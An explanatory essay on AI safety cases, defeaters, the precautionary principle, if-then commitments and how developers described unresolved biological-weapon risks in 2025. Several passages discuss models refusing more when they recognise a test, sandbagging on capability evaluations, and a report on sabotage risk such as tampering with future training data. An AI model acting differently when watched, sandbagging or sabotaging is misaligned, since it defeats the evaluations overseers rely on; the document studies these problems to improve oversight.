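    - Claim 2: The model refuses dangerous requests in tests.
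      - Evidence: A log of 1,000 test requests, of which the model refused 990.
    - Claim 3: The test requests resemble those that customers will make.
      - Evidence: A comparison with requests that customers made to our previous model.
    - Claim 4: The model behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test.
      - Evidence: None. We assume this.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the same content as a diagram. Claims become "goals" in rectangles, arguments become "strategies" in parallelograms, and evidence becomes "solutions" in circles. GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, so Claim 4 would appear as an assumption. For a short argument, an indented list works just as well and is easier to put in an email.

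### A template for showing that a model cannot help hackers

The first detailed templates for AI used inability arguments, in which the developer claims that a system could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one for cyber attacks. It runs from the broadest claim down to test results:

1. **The system poses no unacceptable risk.** The developer divides this claim into separate safety cases for cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and so on.
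2. **It poses no unacceptable cyber risk.** This divides into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks, which do not.
3. **It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks.** The developer lists "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, the system must not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
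4. **It does too badly on proxy tasks to give that help.** The tasks are two sets of puzzles, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
5. **The puzzles and pass marks are good measures.** People at each level of skill try the puzzles, or experts estimate how they would do.
6. **The tests cover the ways an attacker might use the system.** An attacker could ask it for advice, for example, or build an agent that works alone.
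7. **The system stayed below the pass mark.** The evidence is the scores, with an independent review.
8. **The tests brought out everything the system can do.** The testers gave it tools and extra training, and it did not deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

The developer tests the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This is plausible but not certain, since an AI system can fail at simple tasks and still be good at some difficult ones. Nobody can write a test for novel attacks in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline for those.

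Goemans and colleagues include reasons to doubt their own argument. Harm from a novel attack could come faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down. Evaluators might choose puzzles the system does badly on, and a government might have better training data than the testers.

The template treats each claim as either true or false. If a developer were 95% sure of each of eight independent claims, the chance that all eight are true would be about 66% (0.95⁸), although the conclusion could still be true if one were false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work could attach probabilities to the claims. NASA researchers had already examined methods for doing this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results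 in practice.

An inability argument also stops working once tests show that a system could do harm. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold (a control argument) or that the system will behave well despite its capabilities (a trustworthiness argument). Several developers faced this problem in 2025 with the risk that their systems could help people make biological weapons.

### What AI safety cases left out

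In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) think the traditional methods need more adaptation. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. There may be no agreed right answer to score the model against, and an outside supplier may update it without telling the company that uses it. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates and four patterns, which cover discovering capabilities through testing, comparing a system with what it replaces, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold. Comparing a system with its predecessor is practical when nobody can define a correct answer, but showing that the new system is no worse gives weak assurance if nobody ever certified the old one, which they acknowledge is often the case.

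Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the established practice. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases are mostly based on tests in which a finished model did nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training, for example with decisions about what data to use, and to continue it until they retire the system.

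They also want developers to work through the hazards before writing the argument. Developers should remove each hazard if possible, otherwise make it less likely or less harmful, and record what remains. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the usual standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP helps when the possible harm is an existential catastrophe and so seems infinite. It is hard to see how, because no cost would be grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm.

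One of their criticisms is that the template offers evidence for its claim about novel attacks without an argument connecting the two. The omission matters because the evidence, that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond to it, supports the claim that the developer could limit the damage. It does not show that the risk was acceptable in the first place, and writing out the missing step would have made that clear. The complaint about ignoring development is less fair to Goemans and colleagues, who said they were addressing only the decision to deploy.

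### Three ways to attack an argument

Someone with a concern can use the format without writing a whole safety case. They can write a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt one claim, piece of evidence or step of reasoning in someone else's safety case.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sets out a method now usually called eliminative argumentation. It is built around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. On this view, confidence in a claim grows only as people identify defeaters and eliminate them, so a successful test adds confidence only if it removes a particular doubt. The paper illustrates the three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The last column applies them to the company's safety case.

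| Defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | The company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | A customer in an early trial made a dangerous request, and the model complied |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The test log comes from an older version of the model |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is too young to fly | The model may refuse only because it recognises the test |

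Goodenough and colleagues' longer example concerns the keypad of a medical device. The designers claim that its markings are unambiguous because an expert review found no ambiguities and the logs show no user errors. The example lists six doubts about this claim. The experts may have reviewed an old design or reviewed it badly, the logs may be inaccurate, and there may have been too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. The designers have dealt with the first four doubts but not the last two, so confidence in the claim is "4 out of 6".

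This is a count, not a probability. A designer could raise it to "14 out of 16" by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them, without making the keypad any safer. Goodenough and colleagues say that the number of remaining doubts matters more than the total, but a fatal doubt and a minor one each add one to that number, so a decision maker needs to see what the remaining doubts are.

Anyone can invent doubts indefinitely. Goodenough and colleagues stop when no further doubt is credible. That is a matter of judgment, but other people can see where the writer stopped and object.

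### From "the model seems dangerous" to a defeater

If the tester tells the head of testing that "the model seems dangerous", the head of testing can reply that it refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The tester's observation, that the model was more cautious when it mentioned a test, does not contradict the log and is not an example of the model doing harm. It casts doubt on Claim 4, which the company has assumed, and so on the step from tests to ordinary use. The tester can therefore write an undercutting defeater:

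> The test log does not support the claim that the model will refuse dangerous requests after release, because the model may refuse more often when it recognises a test. In forty transcripts, it was more cautious where its output mentioned that it might be in a test. To settle this, we should give it 500 dangerous requests, each in two versions, one worded like our tests and one like customers' messages. If the refusal rate for the customer versions is no more than two percentage points lower, I will withdraw this objection. If the gap is larger, we should not use the log to justify release.

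The head of testing can now disagree with something specific, such as the two-point limit, without having to decide whether the model is dangerous. Using the same requests in both versions also checks one of the innocent explanations, that riskier requests happen to look more like tests.

The forty transcripts are too few to settle the matter. If the model refused 99% of dangerous requests that looked like tests and 95% of those that didn't, the expected difference across twenty requests of each kind would be less than one refusal. With 500 of each, the expected difference would be 20 refusals, and the observed gap in refusal rates would exceed two percentage points about 96% of the time.

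Even a reassuring result would leave a doubt, because the model might recognise the disguised requests as tests without mentioning it. The tester should state this doubt in advance, so that nobody is surprised by a second objection.

A similar observation would belong in a different part of an inability case. If the model gave up early on hacking puzzles when it mentioned a test, that would count against the claim that it was not sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model further on examples of solved tasks. They reason that a model could keep holding back through such training only if its abilities had suddenly jumped, but they add that the training can fail to bring out an ability the model has.

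A defeater shows that a claim lacks support, but the claim may still be true. A contributor to a system safety mailing list pointed out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that some systems with badly flawed safety arguments turn out to be acceptably safe. The tester's message should therefore still include the 5% estimate, because without it a reader may mistake a flaw in the argument for proof of danger.

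### Concerns that fit no existing claim

Many teams have no safety case to criticize. A worried researcher on such a team can write out the argument that colleagues seem to be relying on, starting with "As I understand it, we think the model is safe because it refused nearly all our test requests." If a manager replies that the real reason is something else, the researcher knows which claim to examine.

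A safety case may have no claim about the danger in question. It may cover weapons and hacking, for example, but not the engineer's fear that reviewers are losing the ability to spot dangerous code. Someone with a concern like this can challenge a claim that the case is complete. The template by Goemans and colleagues contains several such claims, including that the developer has identified every major area of risk, every relevant risk model and every important way in which tests could understate a system's ability. The claim about areas of risk also requires that risks which are acceptable individually remain acceptable together, so a diffuse risk can be raised there.

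"You have not thought of everything" is always true, so writing a useful defeater means naming what is missing and explaining why it matters. The engineer could write that the list of risks omits the loss of human reviewing skill, and that the company's plan for handling a faulty AI system depends on that skill.

Completeness claims also have the least support. Goemans and colleagues assume the one about tests without evidence, and put the one about major areas of risk outside the scope of their template. They call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. A concern about a missing risk may therefore be easy to state but have no one clearly responsible for addressing it, because whoever wrote the cyber case is responsible only for cyber attacks.

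### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody used

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

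BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team later wrongly rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

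Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes military safety cases in general as long, obscure documents that consultants wrote to satisfy a rule. Some gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and some GSN diagrams were yards long. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed. He wanted safety cases to be shorter and written in-house with those people's help. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged authors to assume safety. He still considers the method "invaluable". The ministry did not adopt the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues, but the British military's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a chapter on the Nimrod's failings and other common pitfalls.

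A notation can help only if somebody reads the document. But anyone who had read the Nimrod reports could have written a one-sentence rebutting defeater without new research: "The report does not show that we have dealt with every hazard, because the fire hazard at the hot pipe is still open." That sentence would have been much harder to sign off than a thick report.

### Arguing towards the answer you want

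People who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this confirmation bias a basic weakness of safety cases. In a mailing-list post titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers share this bias. She prefers detailed rules based on past experience, like those used in civil aviation, which has an excellent safety record.

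Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha, responded to an earlier paper by Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011). He accepts the danger of bias but thinks a strong regulator can correct it by challenging each case. He also points out that detailed rules rest on their own unproved claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

Leveson thinks such a regulator would need more resources than many countries, including the United States, can practically provide. Britain had about one offshore inspector per oil rig, she wrote, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. AI has a similar shortage. Few outsiders have both the expertise and the access to challenge a developer's argument in detail, as METR has done in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

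Eliminative argumentation is a remedy that an organisation can use internally with fewer resources. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the company's engineers to argue that a system is unsafe, so that their bias helps them find faults. The idea is sensible, but the paper is a company's account of its own method and includes no controlled comparison. The method may also produce the opposite error, because someone whose job is to find doubts will find many and may come to believe them all. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case entirely free of bias.

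### Do safety cases work?

Safety cases have been used for decades, but Habli and colleagues call the evidence for their value "poor". It consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They add that most other safety methods have not passed a rigorous test either, and that the lack of evidence does not show that safety cases fail. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 paper urging AI developers to learn from established practice. That advice rests more on experience and reasoning than on measured results, though it may well be right.

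A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether safety case rules work, because major accidents are too rare and many other things change at the same time. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Vectra found mixed views on whether safety culture had improved.

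None of this work tests whether an executive responds better to a defeater than to an ordinary memo. A defeater is useful even without the notation, because it states the disputed claim and a test that could settle it. Labels such as "undercutting" help the writer find the weak point, but the reader does not need to see them.

### Who should have to prove what?

Under a safety case regime, the organisation that runs a dangerous system has to show that the system is acceptably safe. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were instead expected to show that launching was unsafe. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on an AI developer, because the developer knows its system best, controls most of the evidence, can pay for more, and profits from the release.

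The burden of proof has to have a limit, because nobody can prove that a system is absolutely safe. If any doubt were enough to stop a release, a critic could block every product just by raising one. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at York, suggested that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". Haddon-Cave endorses this more realistic standard.

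A developer with the burden of proof also chooses the argument. Leveson reported that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to avoid strict procedures and save money. Wilkinson replied that the rules in the North Sea had made companies take on more responsibility, at considerable expense. Both can be true, since a weak regulator might accept an argument that a strong one would reject.

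The tester and the company can divide the work. The tester has to give a specific, credible reason why the log does not support Claim 1, and propose a way to check. The tester does not have to show that the model is dangerous, which would take far more time and access. The company then has to run the test, find other evidence for the claim, or record the doubt as a remaining risk for a named person to accept. If the company has done none of these by the release date, the executive should not count the 990 refusals as grounds for releasing the model, but may still have other grounds.

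## When is weak evidence enough to justify acting?

A company that accepts the tester's objection still has to decide whether to release the model, perhaps before anyone can find out whether the danger is real. Governments have faced similar decisions about chemicals, food and pollution for decades, and many follow the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full proof does not justify delaying protective measures. Some of these rules go no further than that, but others could stop almost any new activity.

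### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. They may still decide that a measure costs too much or that the damage would be minor.

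In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof, but the statement does not specify how much they must prove, which matters a great deal in practice. It also requires an open process that examines every alternative, including no action.

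The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for officials. They identify the possible harm, evaluate the science as fully as they can, and state what remains uncertain. They may then fund research, inform the public, restrict a product, ban it or do nothing. Any measure should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, and they should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The measure is provisional. It lasts for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and officials must keep looking for better evidence in the meantime. The Commission also wants them to consider the views of credible scientists who are in the minority, which helps anyone who is among the first to notice a danger.

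European law requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers have to show that a product is dangerous. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities can shift the burden of proof to the producer as a precaution, but only case by case.

Under a rule like Rio's, the tester's company could not dismiss the concern merely because forty transcripts prove nothing. Under one like Wingspread's, the company would have to show that the model behaves as well in use as in tests. Under the Commission's approach, someone would assess the transcripts and then choose among more research, a public warning and a delay.

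### Does the strong version forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) does not object to weak versions like Rio's. He writes that they state a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In one American survey, nearly a fifth of respondents agreed that the country should take no costly steps until it was sure that global warming was a problem.

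Sunstein argues against a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires controls on anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that this version forbids every option, because regulating also creates risks. It would have prohibited all three options for swine flu in 1976. Vaccinating the whole country might harm people, as it did. Leaving people unvaccinated might let a pandemic kill them, and stockpiling the vaccine might cost lives if the virus spread faster than clinics could vaccinate.

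Sunstein thinks the rule appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and forget the harm it might prevent. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

Defenders reply that he is attacking a straw man. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. That reply works well for the Rio Declaration but less well for Wingspread, which does not require the harm to be severe. Requiring a minimum of scientific evidence doesn't remove the difficulty either, because if a precaution's side effects also meet that minimum, the rule still recommends both for and against the precaution.

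### Avoiding the worst case

One repair starts from maximin, a rule in decision theory for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, but following it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the second were almost certain to yield 15.

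In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or only very insecurely.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
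4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The conditions are harder to meet in business. A company that would lose its main product by cancelling a release cares a great deal about the gains it would give up, so it fails the second condition. It might meet that condition if it were only delaying the release by two weeks.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has almost no downside and prevents a catastrophe, nearly any sensible rule will recommend it, so the conditions give little guidance for cases where caution requires large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and points to the varied practices of navigators as better examples.

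### Making the precaution pass its own test

Steel treats the precautionary principle as having three adjustable parts: how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. These can be set differently for each problem, subject to two requirements. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency requirement.

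In 1976, the rule "prevent anything that might kill someone" would have been inconsistent, because the vaccine might kill someone too. A rule against threats that some scientific evidence suggests could kill hundreds of thousands of people would have been consistent, because the virus could plausibly have killed that many and the vaccine could not. Efficiency would then have favoured stockpiling the vaccine over immediate vaccination if both gave enough protection. The officials would still have disagreed about how fast the virus could spread, which was the right question to argue about.

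Steel also explains how to choose the standard of evidence. The decision maker first sets a target level of safety, then accepts the weakest evidence that still gives a consistent rule. Steel's requirements don't determine the level of safety, and people can dispute it.

A writer can apply the consistency test to a request before sending it. If the tester asks for a delay because the model "might harm users", a product manager can answer that the delay might also harm users, perhaps because the new model fixes a security flaw in the old one. The tester needs to say why the harm from releasing would be worse or more likely.

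### What is a cheap test worth?

When people can put rough numbers on a danger, they can compare precautions directly. Suppose a flaw in a new model would cause a loss of 1,000, in thousands of pounds or any other unit, and a safeguard costing 30 would prevent all of it. If p is the probability that the flaw is real, doing nothing costs 1,000p on average. The safeguard is worth buying when

1,000p > 30, or p > 3%.

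At 2%, doing nothing costs 20 on average. The safeguard costs 30, so the company should not buy it yet.

Now suppose a test costs 2. It catches 80% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. The company runs the test and buys the safeguard only if the test flags the model. The average cost has three parts:

- **The test.** The company always pays 2.
- **The safeguard.** The test correctly flags a real flaw in 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of cases, and wrongly flags a harmless model in 0.98 × 0.1 = 9.8%. The company therefore buys the safeguard in 11.4% of cases, at an average cost of 0.114 × 30 = 3.42.
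- **Missed flaws.** The test misses a real flaw in 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of cases, at an average cost of 0.004 × 1,000 = 4.

The total is 2 + 3.42 + 4 = 9.42, less than half the cost of doing nothing, although about six of every seven flags are false alarms. The test is useful because it can change the decision. A flag raises the probability of a flaw from 2% to about 14%, well above the 3% threshold, and a clear result lowers it to about 0.5%. If the test wrongly flagged 60% of harmless models, a flag would raise the probability only to 2.6%. The company would then do nothing whatever the result, and the 2 spent on the test would be wasted.

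The company can use the same figures to decide whether the test is worth the delay. Before counting the delay, the test reduces the average loss from 20 to 7.42, a difference of 12.58. If waiting two weeks would cause a larger loss than that, the company should release the model without the test.

A larger possible loss can also make testing first a mistake. If the flaw would cost 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.3%, and doing nothing at a 2% probability has an expected cost of 200. Testing first has an expected cost of 2 + 3.42 + 40 = 45.42, of which 40 comes from flaws the test misses. Buying the safeguard immediately costs 30. The company could then test with the safeguard in place and remove it later if the results were good enough.

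### When the 2% could be anything from 0.5% to 10%

The 2% may be little better than a guess. With a loss of 1,000, the average cost of testing first is

2 + 30 × (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)) + 1,000 × 0.2p = 5 + 221p.

The table compares the three choices at different probabilities.

| Probability of a flaw | Do nothing | Buy the safeguard now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 30 | 6.1 |
| 2% | 20 | 30 | 9.4 |
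| 10% | 100 | 30 | 27.1 |

Testing first is cheapest when the probability is between about 0.6% and 11.3%, which covers nearly the whole range. At 0.5%, testing costs only 1.1 more than doing nothing. Without the test, the company could lose much more, because the range includes the 3% threshold. It could lose 70 on average by wrongly doing nothing, or 25 by wrongly buying the safeguard.

A wide range is not in itself a reason for more caution. If the company thinks values near 0.5% are much more likely than values near 10%, and the weighted average is still 2%, the calculations above don't change. If it thinks 0.5% and 10% are equally likely, the average is 5.25%, and it should buy the safeguard even without a test. The decision is harder when nobody can say how to weight the range.

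*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for leaning towards pessimism. The first is that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. At 10%, that means testing first, or buying the safeguard if there is no test. The second is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when people know the probabilities. Maximin, which gives all the weight to the worst outcome, would choose the safeguard at any probability above zero, because the worst outcome of testing first is a missed flaw and a total loss of 1,002. Under that rule, no imperfect test could be worth running before the company acts.

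### Asking for steps that bring information

A writer with weak evidence should usually ask first for a reversible step that takes few resources and will show how serious the danger is. Sunstein suggests a similar ladder for governments. Weak evidence might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea from Alan Randall, who wants precautions to both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more likely a precaution is to produce evidence, the less proof he would require before using it.

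The more expensive steps belong in the same message, each with a trigger. A trigger is a level of an indicator, agreed in advance, that leads to a named action. Without one, the decision maker can pay for the research, receive a worrying result and then have to argue again about whether to act. Russell Alexander was asking for a trigger in March 1976 when he wanted to know what evidence would make the CDC stockpile the swine flu vaccine instead of using it.

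Triggers are particularly useful for diffuse risks, because they supply a definite moment for action when the harm has none. The engineer who worried that reviewers were losing their skill could propose this:

> Each quarter we will plant 20 faults in the AI system's code. If reviewers find fewer than 16, we will plant 50 more that month. If they find fewer than 40 of those, engineers will review at least half of all changes until the reviewers pass.

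Suppose the reviewers can still find 90% of faults. In any quarter, there is a 4% chance that bad luck leads to the second round. This will probably happen at least once in five years, but it only means planting some more faults. The chance that bad luck alone triggers an expensive review in those five years is below 1%. If the reviewers now find only 70% of faults, the two rounds will detect the decline about 70% of the time in one quarter and about 91% of the time within two. A single round of 20 faults would detect the decline slightly more often, but it would also trigger needless reviews far more often.

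### If-then commitments

AI developers use triggers on a larger scale in if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise tighter security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Such promises let people who disagree about likelihood agree on a plan. A sceptic who thinks models will never reach the capability gives up little by agreeing, and a worried colleague gets a decision on what the developer will do before there is pressure to meet a release date.

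Bengio and colleagues compare the commitments of a dozen developers as they stood in 2025. Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" level of risk and to stop development at its "critical" level. Nvidia used a risk score to decide who had to approve a model, from its engineers up to an independent committee. Magic, a smaller company, set numerical thresholds on capability tests. Developers also differed in how often they tested and how much margin they left between a warning and the threshold.

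The weakest commitments have vague triggers. "Meaningfully help" could describe saving a novice an hour in the library or replacing years of training, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same test results meet it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put off defining the safety levels above its third. A developer can make a trigger less vague by specifying the test, the comparison group and the score, but a precise trigger can still measure the wrong thing. Some laws impose duties when a model is trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power after training instead.

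Precise triggers can still fail if people move or waive them once a model reaches them, much as Lawrence Mulloy kept waiving the shuttle's launch constraint. An AI company faces similar pressure, because the trigger goes off just when the company has finished an expensive model and wants to sell it. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

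Some triggers will prove badly chosen, so companies need to be able to change them. A reasonable compromise is to let a company change a trigger only before it has seen the results, or to apply the new level only from the next model onwards. In either case, someone outside the release team should approve the change and publish the reasons. At least some triggers have led to action despite commercial pressure, as when several developers added safeguards in 2025.

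### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Policymakers risk acting too early or waiting too long, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". It is worse for AI because capabilities can change within months, while major laws take years. Developers also keep much of what they know about training and testing to themselves, so policymakers have less information than the companies do. And companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

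The dilemma is less severe if policymakers can gather evidence instead of choosing between acting and waiting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, which it calls "evidence-generating policy". Developers would publish more about their safety practices and tests. The law would protect employees who report dangers and outside researchers who test models, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm after release. The report also recommends that policymakers accept evidence other than observed harm, such as simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to make a model misbehave. It expects that thresholds will need to be updated and sometimes replaced with a different measure.

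These measures are relatively cheap and easy to reverse, but they have limits. Reports of harm come too late for a danger whose first case would be a catastrophe. Tests before release can help with such dangers only if they work, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the test in the example caught only 40% of real flaws instead of 80%, testing first at a probability of 2% would cost 17.2 on average, not much less than the 20 for doing nothing. If it caught only 20%, testing first would cost 21.1, more than doing nothing.

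*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of evidence can cause harm by leading governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. It argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, which is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But this doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. Some alarms do prove false, though Hansen and Tickner confirmed only four of the 88 alleged false alarms they examined.

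Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. There is no set of similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so the published figures are personal judgments that look like measurements. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such figures, and should prefer policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

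A government that refuses to spend 30 to prevent a loss of 1,000 is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 3%, even if it never states a probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate cannot settle the decision when its plausible range runs from well below that threshold to well above it. Their argument is weaker against the tester's 5%, because two weeks of tests could show whether that estimate was too high.

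The two camps are closer on evidence than on restrictions. Casper and Kapoor both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan advised on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as an important policy goal in its own right. Their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A backup plan for a hospital or a power grid would help with many dangers besides AI, so officials can justify it without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. But someone who asks a government to halt AI development must explain why the danger is likely and severe enough to outweigh the halt's drawbacks.

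## How have AI developers and reviewers described risks they could not rule out?

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. Under an if-then commitment in the company's policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had no proof that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out.

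### Precautions without proof, 2025

Anthropic said on 22 May that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It applied the protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step while it studied the model further. These protections included filters that block dangerous answers about biology and tighter security against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

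In a small trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic treated a factor of 2.8 or less as acceptable and a factor of 5 or more as a significant extra risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rely on.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Under OpenAI's policy, a "High" rating in biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but wrote that "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach". It treated the model as High, added the safeguards that go with the rating, and released it.

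Both companies admitted that they had not shown the danger was real and explained what they would do anyway. Anthropic's wording is harder to misread because OpenAI's "High" rating sounds like a finding. Anyone who repeats the rating without OpenAI's explanation presents a precaution as a claim about what the model can do.

Some critics thought the precautions were too weak. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that, about a week before applying its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had narrowed it to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. The exception may be justified, since such employees are very hard to stop. But changing the standard so close to the release made it harder for outsiders to believe that it was constraining the company.

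Sceptics had the opposite complaint, that a better plan on paper doesn't show that a novice could carry it out in a laboratory. This is a fair criticism of the trial, but neither company had claimed to have shown this. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. If a developer must show that a model is safe before leaving out the safeguards, it must include them when a trial is inconclusive.

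### What "very low" referred to

In October 2025 Anthropic published its first full report on a more speculative danger, that a model might act against its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used "sabotage risk" as shorthand for the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Its summary put this risk at "very low, but not completely negligible".

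The rating therefore covered both a catastrophe itself and actions that would help cause one later, such as tampering with the training data of future models. It did not cover people misusing a model. Bowman and colleagues defined the harm carefully but gave no percentage for "very low" in the summary. Experiments on probability words suggest that readers would assign very different percentages to the phrase.

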